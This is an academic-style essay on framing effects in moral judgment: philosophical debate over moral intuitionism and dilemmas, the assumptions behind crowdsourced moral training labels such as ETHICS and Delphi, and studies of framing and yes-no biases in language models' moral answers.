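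The weakest premise is the one about the error rate of moral beliefs in general. Many of the experiments use cases that people find difficult, which makes them a biased sample for estimating that rate. Hermann says that the studies show, at most, what can interfere with true moral beliefs. Demaree-Cotton points out that our poor judgments about very distant objects do not show that our eyesight is unreliable in general. Bedke adds that framing and order affect judgments in several other domains, and that we don't conclude that all judgments in those domains are unreliable. Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that we can often check judgments in other fields independently, for example by measurement, but that argument would rest on the lack of such checks in ethics rather than on framing.

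Hermann also objects that it is odd to describe people as assigning probabilities to their moral beliefs, except in unusual situations. In one experiment, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotized people to feel a flash of disgust whenever they read a certain word, then asked them to judge stories containing it. Hermann agrees that it would make sense for a participant to wonder how likely her judgment was to be correct, but denies that every moral belief is open to reasonable doubt in this way.

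The point about oddness isn't very persuasive. People don't normally assign probabilities to their childhood memories either, but research on false memories could still give them reason to doubt some of those memories. The point about reasonable doubt is stronger. If a survey found that a change of wording led people to approve of killing for fun, most of us would suspect the survey was flawed. Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that our confidence has plenty of support, including almost universal agreement, and that anyone disposed to cite that support meets his requirement. That may be true, but it would make the requirement very easy to meet.

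### Whether answering a doubt requires an argument

In *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* (2013), Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow accept that people may need to respond to evidence of bias, but deny that this makes their justification inferential. They think Sinnott-Armstrong relies on a dubious assumption about defeat. A defeater is information that takes away a belief's justification. As Bedke explains their view, someone who shows that the defeater doesn't apply gets back the justification she had before.

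Suppose you see a red wall, and someone tells you that there may be a red light shining on it. You check, and the light is white. Seeing the wall again justifies you in believing that it is red. Finding that the light is white removes the doubt, but it is not evidence that the wall is red, since white light shines on walls of every color. Similarly, someone who learns about order effects might remember that she first judged Switch before reading any other case. That would remove one reason for doubt without giving her an argument that turning the trolley is permissible. Demaree-Cotton makes the same point in her own defense of intuitions, and notes that Tolhurst had made a similar one.

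This seems right about information that only removes a doubt, but some information also supports the belief itself. If a woman learns that 99% of moral beliefs like hers are true, she can infer that hers is probably true. So whether her justification is still non-inferential may depend on how she answered the doubt. This hardly matters for most practical purposes, because on either view she can't simply ignore the evidence.

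### Intuitions about what counts for and against an act

An intuitionist who follows Ross can give up verdicts on difficult cases and still rely on intuitions about what counts for or against an act. Andow tested whether framing affects these intuitions and got mixed results. In his six experiments, between about 6% and 40% of participants disagreed with claims that intuitionists consider obvious, such as that a bystander's death counts against an act that causes it.

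Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that some of these people had taken "counts against" to mean that the agent shouldn't act. Dabbagh ran two experiments, with 427 and 399 people. About half of each group saw Andow's wording, and the rest saw a longer version. In the longer version, participants first said what the agent should do and read an explanation that difficult decisions have positive and negative aspects. They then judged whether the bystander's death, "evaluated on its own", counted against acting, and whether saving the five counted in favor.

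| Result | Andow's wording | Longer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the statements, experiment 1 | 70% | 90% |
| Agreed with the statements, experiment 2 | 66% | 87% |
| Gave different answers for Switch and Footbridge, experiment 1 | 23% | 10% |
| Gave different answers for Switch and Footbridge, experiment 2 | 26% | 12% |
| Agreed that saving the five counts in favor in Switch, when Switch came first | 91% | 95% |
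| Agreed that saving the five counts in favor in Switch, when it came after Footbridge | 62% | 93% |

The longer wording almost eliminated an order effect of 29 percentage points. About as many participants agreed with the longer statements as correctly worked out which of three people was the shortest (89% and 90%). Much of the remaining disagreement may therefore come from people who weren't paying attention.

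These results are encouraging for intuitionists, but the longer wording makes them hard to interpret. Dabbagh changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered. The statements also described the bystander's death as "a negative aspect" before asking whether it counted against the act, and Dabbagh acknowledges that people may have been agreeing with that description. The experiments included no moral statements that an attentive reader should have rejected, so they can't distinguish people who understood the question from people who tend to agree with whatever they read.

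In Andow's clearest experiment, about reasons for and against acting, order still affected answers, and up to a quarter of participants answered inconsistently. Both researchers also used cases where the relevant considerations are obvious, and Andow suspects that intuitions would be less secure in subtler ones. On balance, intuitions about reasons are probably steadier than verdicts, though not immune to framing. Dabbagh adds that failing to find unreliability doesn't prove that moral intuitions are reliable.

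Someone may be certain that one death counts against turning the trolley and that five lives count in favor, and still not know whether to turn it. An intuitionist who retreats to claims about reasons like these would need something more to justify a verdict.

### Changed verdicts and changed choices

The error calculations assumed that each case has exactly one correct answer. If genuine moral dilemmas exist, that assumption is sometimes false, and a framing effect doesn't always involve an error.

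Suppose Sophie would choose to save her son if the guard asked which child should live, but her daughter if he asked which child should die. His wording would determine her choice, but she would not be making a moral mistake in either case if neither the requirement to save her son nor the requirement to save her daughter overrides the other. If she instead judged under one wording that saving her daughter was wrong, and under the other that it wasn't, one of those judgments would be false, as long as "wrong" meant the same thing both times.

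What follows from a changed answer therefore depends on what the person was asked.

| What changes between the frames | If one requirement overrides the other | If neither overrides the other |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses A, then chooses B | One choice is mistaken | Neither choice need be mistaken |
| She says the requirement to do A overrides, then says the requirement to do B does | One judgment is false | Both judgments are false |
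| She says A is wrong, then says A is not wrong, in the same sense of "wrong" | One judgment is false | One judgment is false |
| She says she ought to do A, then says she ought to do B | One judgment is false | Both can be true, if "ought" refers only to a reason that nothing overrides |

The words "in the same sense" matter. In a genuine dilemma, saving the daughter is wrong in the weaker of Sinnott-Armstrong's two senses, because it violates a requirement that nothing overrides, but not in the stronger one. If a change of wording led Sophie to use "wrong" in a different sense, both of her judgments could be true, though she might not realize she was making different claims.

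The disease problem and the kidney studies belong in the first row of the table, because participants chose a program or a patient. If neither option was morally better, a changed answer need not be a moral mistake. The best-replicated framing effect is therefore weak evidence that moral *judgments* are unreliable. The trolley results of Lanteri and colleagues are better evidence, because participants judged whether turning the trolley was acceptable.

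Changing one's choice can still be harmful. Sartre's student could leave his mother to join the Free French, then turn back halfway and find that she had died. Neither decision would necessarily have been wrong when he made it, but together they would have achieved less than either plan carried through. And if wording consistently tips choices in one direction, whoever words the question can influence who lives and who dies, which might be unfair even if no individual choice was mistaken.

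### Whether the argument undermines the case for dilemmas

In defending dilemmas, Sinnott-Armstrong asks readers to agree with some moral claims, for example that Sophie is morally required to save her son and morally required to save her daughter. If moral intuitions need independent support, so do the intuitions behind these claims.

The argument from symmetry starts from the claim that there is no morally relevant difference between the two requirements, and infers that neither overrides the other. It also assumes that there is a requirement on each side. That assumption resembles the claims about reasons that Andow and Dabbagh tested, which is mildly reassuring. But a requirement is more than a reason, and their experiments didn't test claims about requirements.

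Cases without symmetry are more vulnerable to framing effects. Someone might agree that the student's duty to his mother and his duty to fight are incomparable when the story is told one way, and disagree when it is told another way. Unstable intuitions could even make a case look like a dilemma when it isn't one. A person who favors the mother on Monday and the war on Tuesday may conclude that neither duty overrides the other, even though one does and she has failed to see which.

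The same doubts apply to some of Sinnott-Armstrong's examples against "ought implies can", because people's judgments about what a sleeping train passenger ought to do depended on whether the story called the passenger "you" or "Alex". But his opponents also rely partly on the intuitive appeal of their principles, so framing effects give neither side a clear advantage.

His position is safer than it might seem because he defends the *possibility* of genuine dilemmas. He has to show that the idea is coherent and that the arguments against it fail, which doesn't require reliable verdicts about actual cases. Recognizing a particular dilemma is harder because, by his own standard, someone who feels sure that neither of her conflicting requirements overrides the other needs a reason to believe it besides the feeling.

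## What is assumed when moral judgments become training labels

Sinnott-Armstrong wants people to find support for a moral intuition besides the intuition itself. Developers who turn moral judgments into training labels usually look for agreement from more people instead. Whether that helps depends on what is wrong with the judgments and on choices the developers made before anyone answered, such as who wrote the cases, what people were asked and which answers they could give.

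### How researchers build moral datasets

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected 39.6 million decisions about a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. Visitors to their website saw two outcomes, each fatal to a different group of characters, and clicked on one to answer "What should the self-driving car do?" They could not answer that it didn't matter. A program generated the scenarios, mostly from about 26 million possible ones, so each received fewer than two answers on average.

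The researchers estimated how much each of nine factors, such as age or the number of lives, changed the chance that people would spare a group, because each case had too few answers for a majority verdict to mean much. For age the estimate was 0.49, meaning that people were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. In a straight choice between a young group and an old one, that corresponds to roughly 75% sparing the young group and 25% the old one.

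*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict ordinary moral judgments. For its short everyday cases, paid online workers each wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Five other workers then labeled each scenario, and the researchers kept it if at least four of them agreed. In other parts of the dataset, workers judged, for example, whether an excuse was "reasonable" or which of two experiences was more "pleasant". The longer cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers kept posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement.

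A year later, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a system trained to answer moral questions in short phrases such as "it's rude". Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contained 1.7 million examples. The researchers took the judgments unchanged from earlier datasets, mainly Social Chemistry 101, for which online workers had written rules of thumb about situations from Reddit, an advice column and a collection of stories. The Norm Bank also included the short everyday cases from ETHICS, so any flaw in those labels passed into Delphi's training. On examples it hadn't seen, Delphi gave the expected judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model of the time.

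Researchers still use these datasets. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) draws on both ETHICS and the Norm Bank. Newer datasets apply similar methods to other material. Moralise, a 2025 dataset described in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026), has 2,528 images, each with a single label of "morally wrong" or "not morally wrong". For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators read 100 dilemmas and decided which of two options the person should follow. For *ABHBench* (2026), which takes its dilemmas from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, three of the paper's authors rated the moral dimensions of 30 scenes. Their agreement was very high (0.878 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but people who work on the same project are more likely to agree than strangers are.

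Anyone who treats human moral judgments as ground truth assumes that each case has one correct answer, that the answer does not depend on the wording of the question, and that asking people once is enough.

### One correct answer for each case

Hendrycks and colleagues left out hard cases, which made it safer to assume that each scenario had a single correct answer. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and threw out scenarios on which the workers disagreed. That is sensible for a test of basic moral knowledge, since a system that fails to label kicking a dog as wrong is unlikely to do better on mercy killing. But a high score is little evidence of how a system would handle the cases where people would most want guidance.

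The rule that four of five workers must agree can also pass scenarios on which people are evenly split. Suppose the population is split this way. Five people can answer yes or no in 32 equally likely ways, and at least four of them agree in 12 of those, so the scenario has a 37.5% chance of passing. If the four must also agree with the writer's label, the chance is about 19%. This probably did little damage to ETHICS, because the writers had tried to produce clear cases and the researchers rechecked part of the test data. It would matter much more to a developer who applied the same rule to real dilemmas. The 95% rule for Reddit posts is far stricter. An evenly split case with 100 independent votes would almost never pass it.

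Agreement also depends on who is asked. When Hendrycks and colleagues had ten workers in India label each of the short test cases, the majority answer matched the existing label 93.9% of the time. They suspected that many mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms and other misunderstandings. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

They also set aside about 1,000 Reddit posts on which voters were split between 40–60 and 60–40, and left them unlabeled. They used these to test whether language models were less certain about contested cases than about clear ones. When a contested case and a clear case were paired at random, the three models tested were less certain about the contested one between 56% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model could therefore do well on the labeled cases even though its certainty gave little indication of which cases divide people.

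Other researchers keep the hard cases but ask annotators a different question about them. MoralChoice, a 2023 dataset, has 687 scenarios with an easy answer and 680 ambiguous ones. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) explains that MoralChoice's annotators judged whether each action breaks any of ten common rules, such as "Do not kill". In an ambiguous scenario, such as one about a relative who wants help to die, both actions may break a rule, so the labels can record the conflict without resolving it. Such labels are closer to Sinnott-Armstrong's description of a dilemma than "wrong" or "not wrong", although breaking a rule is not quite the same as violating a moral requirement.

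Researchers can easily lose this advantage when they reuse the data. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) keeps only the ambiguous scenarios in which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions breaks the rule the scenario was about. This filter gives a clear standard for comparing people with models, but it would also exclude Sophie's choice, where the same rule counts against both options.

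A third approach is to allow more answers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,939 posts from early 2025 on a Reddit forum. Commenters there can blame the person who wrote the post, the other people involved, everyone or no one, or say they need more information. Jiang and colleagues also have a label for acts that are up to the individual. These options let people avoid condemning anyone, but they don't let people say that someone faced two requirements and had to violate one.

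Social Chemistry 101 at least preserves some information about disagreement. Each of its judgments has a score from 0 to 4 that estimates how widely people share it, and *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses these scores to pick out 4,678 contested situations. But the scores don't show why people disagree.

### Why more annotators don't remove a shared bias

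Dataset builders take some precautions against framing. Awad and colleagues randomized which group would survive if the car stayed on course, and Hendrycks and colleagues randomized the order in which workers saw experiences to rank. These precautions work when different people see different versions and the researchers combine the answers, but they don't help with wording that everyone sees.

Jiang and colleagues went further and assumed that wording doesn't matter when they built their data. Software rewrote many of the judgments as questions or as statements to accept or reject, then attached the answer that followed from the original label. For example, it changed the statement that it is kind to protect other people's feelings to say that it is rude, and marked the new version as false. Most such changes are surely harmless, but nobody asked people about the new versions, so we can't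 tell from the data where people would have answered differently.

A common response to unreliable judgments is to collect more of them. Jiang and colleagues describe, without committing themselves to it, how a believer in objective moral truth might defend this. One person's guess at the number of marbles in a jar may be far off, but the average of many guesses is usually closer, and perhaps the average of many moral judgments is closer to the moral truth. Averaging works for marbles because some people guess too high and others too low. If the glass makes the jar look fuller, nearly everyone guesses too high, and another thousand guesses will make the average more precise without correcting it.

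The disease problem works like the misleading glass, since 72% favored the sure program under the "saved" wording and only 22% under the "die" wording. Suppose a developer recruits *n* annotators (an odd number) for each wording and uses the majority answer as the label. If each annotator independently favors the sure program with probability *p*, then:

probability that the label is "sure program" = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k greater than n/2

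Here k is the number of annotators who favor the sure program, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators out of n.

| Annotators for each wording | Label is "sure program", "saved" wording | Label is "sure program", "die" wording | The two wordings get opposite labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 22% | 62% |
| 5 | 86% | 7% | 81% |
| 25 | 99% | 0.1% | 99% |

Adding annotators reduces the random error that comes from who happened to answer. Under the first wording, the share of annotators who favor the sure program typically differs from the true share by about 20 percentage points with five annotators and about 9 with 25. The 50-point gap between the wordings doesn't shrink. A developer who uses both wordings with 25 annotators therefore gets two labels that look secure but contradict each other. A developer who uses only one wording would see no sign of the problem.

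Throwing out cases with low agreement doesn't solve this either. If four of five people must agree, the "saved" version would enter the dataset labeled "sure program" 57% of the time and "gamble" only 2% of the time. The "die" version would enter labeled "gamble" 70% of the time and "sure program" 1% of the time. People agree fairly well within each version because they have all read the same words. A 95% rule would exclude both versions, so strict agreement rules do protect against this, but they also leave out most questions that people argue about.

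A frame reverses a majority label only if it moves opinion across 50%. Reading Footbridge first made people less willing to accept turning the trolley in both Lanteri and colleagues' experiment and the Göttingen experiment, but it would have reversed the majority label only in Göttingen. Cases where opinion is already divided are therefore most at risk.

The Reddit data have their own framing problem, because the person who wants a verdict also writes the story, and voters don't read the other party's account. Hendrycks and colleagues counted votes by adding up the approval each comment received. People usually read a comment before approving it, so a hundred votes on one thread are weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgments.

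### Asking once

Boerstler and colleagues point out that surveys of moral preferences for AI almost always ask each person a given question only once. Awad and colleagues say it is extremely unlikely that any visitor to the Moral Machine saw the same dilemma twice, so its 39.6 million decisions can't be used to measure how often people would have answered the same dilemma differently a second time.

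How much this matters depends on what the labels are for. People in the kidney studies hardly ever changed their answers to easy questions, so a dataset that contains only clear cases is fairly safe. An average over thousands of people is fairly safe too. The problem is more serious for a system that tries to learn one person's values, because it can't average over many people.

Jiang and colleagues came close to avoiding the problem in an improved version of Delphi. They had at least three annotators check the system's answers to 78,131 questions from the public, and they trained it on the annotators' differing answers instead of choosing one. This preserves differences between people, but it can't show whether any of them would give the same answer if asked again later.

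### What an even split can mean

In a hypothetical dataset item modeled on Sophie's choice, a fire has trapped a mother's twins, Anna and Ben, in separate rooms, and she can carry out only one. Annotators see the question "Which child should she save?" and two possible answers, Anna and Ben. Of 100 annotators, 50 choose Anna and 50 choose Ben. At least four different states of opinion among the annotators could produce this result.

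| State of opinion | What the annotators think | Why they split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Half are convinced that she should save Anna, and half that she should save Ben | They report their real views |
| Indifference | She may save either child, and would do no wrong by leaving the other | They pick at random |
| Uncertainty | One choice is better, but they can't tell which | They guess |
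| Genuine moral dilemma | She is morally required to save each child, and neither requirement overrides the other | They pick one because the form makes them |

The developer sees 50 and 50 in every row, but the right response differs from row to row. If the annotators disagree, half of them think the mother acts wrongly whichever child she saves, and a machine that has to act for all of them needs some fair way to settle the dispute. If they are uncertain, more information might help, for example about which room is burning faster. If they see a genuine dilemma, no information of that kind will help, and they may think remorse is appropriate whatever she does. Tossing a coin is obviously fine only if they are indifferent.

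Real annotators would probably be a mixture of all four groups. Asking them again a week later would help identify the ones with firm opinions, because they would mostly give the same answers, but it wouldn't separate the other three.

Forced choices also turn trivial influences into labels. Suppose every annotator is indifferent, but listing Anna first on the form leads 60% of them to choose her. In a group of 25 annotators, the majority would then choose Anna about 85% of the time. The dataset would record that the mother should save Anna, although none of the annotators believes this.

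A lopsided result can mislead in the same way. For *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) surveyed people in the United States and Britain. They asked one group whether self-driving cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men, and 87.7% chose to save the women. They gave another group the further option of treating the lives of men and women equally, and 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was also the most common answer for age, fitness and social status. Bigman and Gray concluded that the Moral Machine had found a preference for inequality largely because it did not let people express a preference for equality.

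In their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues conceded that visitors couldn't state such a preference directly, but pointed out that the new option was itself framed, since the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third didn't. One could just as accurately have described the third option as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray used a less attractive wording in a second study, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. For gender, 92.6% still chose equality, so wording can't explain the whole result.

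The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who used sliders to show how much each factor should count, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. On age, most leaned toward saving the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment. On social status, people had favored high-status characters when choosing between accidents, but the most common slider position was equal treatment. The sliders started at an estimate of each person's preferences, which may have influenced where people left them, though more than 99% moved at least one.

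Neither side seems to have shown what people "really" think about age. Awad and colleagues allow that the two methods may bring out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". If so, a label such as "cars should favor children" reflects both what people value and how they were asked.

### Labels as predictions of what people say

A developer can defend such labels by saying that they are meant to record only what people say is right, not what is right. Jiang and colleagues take this position. They distinguish the claim that people think abandoning babies is bad from the claim that abandoning babies *is* bad, and say that Delphi is built on claims of the first kind.

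This answers the worry about cases without a correct answer. Even if Sophie faces a genuine dilemma, there is a fact about how many people would tell her to save her son. But it makes wording more important, because people answer the "saved" and "die" versions of the disease problem differently, and a system has to predict both answers. On this view, a system that favored the sure program in one version and the gamble in the other would be predicting people correctly, so a framing effect in a model can be a sign of accuracy.

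The researchers don't always limit their claims to predicting people's moral judgments. Hendrycks and colleagues describe ETHICS as a test of whether models can predict widespread moral judgments, but they also say its everyday cases test knowledge of what *should* be, as opposed to what is. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that using the majority vote as the gold standard for their test data is a prescriptive choice.

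The defense also fails once a prediction decides what a system does. In one of their own experiments, Jiang and colleagues had another program write stories one sentence at a time. Delphi scored five possible continuations, and the program normally used the one with the highest moral score. The stakes were low and the stories improved by the researchers' measures, but a prediction of people's moral judgments still determined how each story continued. Awad and colleagues hope that society can decide what is right and make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". Predicting those preferences correctly doesn't show that they are worth following, so anyone who builds such a machine needs a separate reason to think they are.

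### Critics of moral benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that a benchmark makes sense only if there is some ground truth to compare a system's output with. Researchers who build moral benchmarks therefore tacitly assume that moral facts exist and that we can know them. Both assumptions are controversial. Some philosophers hold that moral claims are more like exclamations, neither true nor false, and others hold that they are all false.

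Jiang and colleagues reply that they don't need to decide whether moral facts exist. People who believe in moral facts can see a large collection of judgments as a step toward discovering them, and people who don't can see it as a description of a shared moral outlook. This reply seems right for a test of prediction, which needs only facts about what people say. The criticism is much stronger against anyone who reports a high score as evidence that a system knows right from wrong.

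*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a direct response to Delphi, calls it a category error to train a model of morality on crowdsourced judgments without any ethical framework. Critics also worried that a system that gives the most common answer to moral questions inevitably tells people what to do. Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a survey reports the percentage of people in a country who hold a view, whereas Delphi answers "it's wrong", with no percentage and no mention of who thinks so. The researchers do warn users not to treat Delphi as a moral authority.

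Another objection was that Delphi learns from people who contradict each other. Jiang and colleagues reply that moral philosophers also start from conflicting intuitions. Philosophers adjust their judgments and principles until the two fit together, a method Rawls called reflective equilibrium. This is a good reply to the claim that conflicting inputs are useless in principle, but a majority vote on each item doesn't adjust the judgments to fit together. It would give the two versions of the disease problem opposite labels and leave that conflict in the dataset. The researchers admit that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies as these philosophical theories require. They also accept that judgments from a crowd carry its shared prejudices, and propose adding general principles of justice as a constraint.

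*Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) makes a more practical complaint. For the paper, philosophers relabeled 100 random examples from each of three parts of ETHICS and found many poor questions or labels. In the part on utilitarianism, they disagreed with 19% of the labels, though with a sample of 100 the true figure could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. They consider their labels more expert than those of the online workers. That is debatable here, because the question was which of two experiences is more pleasant, and philosophers have no special training in that. But if trained readers reject about a fifth of the labels, small differences between high scores on that part mean very little.

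*Position* (2026) argues that moral theories have no shared ground truth, so each benchmark's makers construct their own, and the results are hard to compare. It proposes that experts write down which principles each theory endorses and how they apply. That would give a firmer basis for judging what a utilitarian would say, but not for judging whether the utilitarian is right.

Even when a label is correct, the reasons for choosing it can also differ. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) has people rejudge cases from ETHICS, then compares people with models on whether they choose the same label and whether they give similar reasons for it. Two annotators might both call a lie wrong, one because it broke a promise and the other because it hurt someone. They would give a system the same label to learn from, but they would disagree about a lie that broke a promise and hurt nobody.

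## How framing changes the moral judgments of language models

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. Its developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to behave like a helpful assistant. The model could pick up human framing effects at either stage. The way a question is laid out could also produce framing effects that people don't have.

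Framing effects are easier to test in models than in people, because a researcher can give the same model both versions of a case in separate conversations, where neither answer affects the other. The researcher can then count how often the two answers conflict, instead of estimating this from the difference between two groups of people who saw different versions.

### Omission bias and yes–no bias

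The main comparison with people comes from Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several models. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In 13 dilemmas, a moral rule conflicted with doing the most good. In the other nine, self-interest conflicted with the common good, such as in deciding whether to save water in a drought.

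On the first kind of dilemma, the models showed a stronger omission bias, or tendency to favor doing nothing, than people did. The bias also appeared in decisions about whether to help others. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it required none.

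Most of the models also had a yes–no bias. Suppose you are in an important meeting when your roommate has a serious problem. If you answer "no" to "Do you leave the meeting to help?", you should answer "yes" to "Do you stay in the meeting?" The models tended to answer "no" to both. Omission bias can't explain this, because the second "no" means leaving the meeting. In an experiment with everyday cases adapted from Reddit and 491 human participants, this kind of rewording made an average difference of 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models.

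The yes–no bias is clearly a framing effect, since the two questions offer the same choice. Omission bias is harder to classify, because some people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it and would consider the difference between acting and doing nothing morally relevant.

### Tests of newer models

Those four models are now out of date, and none of the newer tests described here repeats the comparison with people. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) says it is still unsettled whether such effects are larger in models than in humans. The newer tests show that the effects persist but vary a lot from model to model.

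In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 218 pairs of cases. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to put it down. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether to have him do it. In the second, he will do it unless someone stops him, and the question is whether to stop him. Answering "no" to both questions leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second. The table shows some of the results.

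| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Total with conflicting outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0.5% | 18% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 27% |

Larger models answered "no" to both questions less often than smaller ones in all three families where Lee and colleagues could compare them. But this measure alone is not enough to judge a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "no" to both much less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet its answers conflicted more often because it leaned toward intervening.

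These percentages probably overstate how often the problem arises elsewhere, because Lee and colleagues selected contested cases. The eight models in their main test answered "no" to both an average of 30% of the time on the selected cases and about 12% on a sample of the rejected ones. A more basic problem is that the test can't separate the two biases that Cheung and colleagues distinguished, one toward inaction and the other toward the word "no", because "no" always meant inaction.

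Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, varied the wording of a proposal instead. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked whether they agreed that "They should" do something, or that "They should not". Four small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), disagreed with the first statement 76% of the time and the second 77% of the time. The researchers therefore counted support for the action as rising from 24% to 77% when "not" was added. Their headline figure of 76 points is less informative because it comes from a longer wording that also mentioned the goal of the action. The commercial models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, were mostly steadier, but agreement between models fell from 73% to 59% when the proposal was negated.

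Disagreeing with both statements can be coherent, because an action may be permissible without being required. But that doesn't seem to explain these responses, since people who read 198 of them in full found only one that explicitly called the action permissible.

Changing who tells a story can affect a model's moral verdict more than changing the story's details. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B on Reddit posts. Small edits, such as a different location, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. This is hardly more than noise, since the models' verdicts varied between runs on 4% to 13% of unchanged posts. Retelling the story from another point of view, or without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%. Changes to the instructions had an even larger effect. Agreement between formats fell to 67.6% when the prompt asked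 for the explanation before the verdict or had the instructions in a different place.

Loaded language also affects models' medical choices. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) added information about patients' wealth, race or caregiving duties in neutral or moralized wording. With moralized wording, GPT-5 mini changed its choice nearly every time. GPT-5.2 changed its choice more often mainly when the moralized information was about wealth, where the rate of changes doubled. Moralized wording may also hint at what the writer wants, so this isn't as clean a test as swapping "approve" for "oppose".

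### The mechanics of the prompt

Some of these shifts may have little to do with morality. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave self-driving car dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models' preferences broadly resembled people's but were often more extreme. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

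A model that answers "no" too often may favor the word itself, its position among the answers, or the verdict it expresses. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate these influences. Huang ran 1.35 million trials with twenty dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, varying whether the question asked about approving or opposing, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels.

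The largest apparent yes–no biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. Several of the newest models had a different problem. GPT-5.6-Luna had a strong bias toward the affirmative verdict (+0.42, where 0 means no bias), but other biases in the opposite direction hid it, so the model seemed almost unbiased when Huang only reversed the question (−0.08). Reversing the question is the obvious check for a developer to run, but it would have missed this bias.

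Huang also found that framing matters most when a model is nearly undecided. The pattern fits a simple equation:

probability of approving = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is how strongly the model favors the act on a graded scale, where 0 means evenly balanced. The frame adds m to θ in one version and subtracts it in the other. The smaller s is, the more decisive the model. Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.3. At θ = 0, the model approves 66% of the time in one version and 34% in the other. At θ = 1, the figures are 98% and 94%.

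So a model can be very susceptible to framing and still look steady on easy cases. GPT-5.4 mini was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and the frame still barely changed its answers, so it really was steady. Gemini 3 Flash had an equally small average bias, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and its average was small largely because two opposing biases canceled out. A dataset that leaves out contested cases, as ETHICS does, is therefore poorly suited to detecting framing effects.

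Having a model reason before it answers helps, but not reliably. It greatly reduced the apparent bias of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the effect of position but not the effect of the word. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning cut the average rate of answering "no" to both versions from 30% to 14%, but raised the rate of answering "yes" to both from 6% to 14%. Telling models to imagine the case with the default reversed raised the rate of "no" to both to 57%. People became more consistent when researchers showed them equivalent cases side by side, but these models had to imagine the second case.

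### Pretraining and later training

Pretraining is the obvious possible cause when a model's answers shift in the same direction as people's. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, explain that language models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in their training text. Early models seem to have absorbed some human moral patterns. In *A moral Turing test*, two GPT-3.5 models showed the same difference in their judgments of personal and impersonal sacrifices (as in Footbridge and Switch) as 30 people did. The models may have learned it from ordinary moral talk or from the many published discussions of trolley problems.

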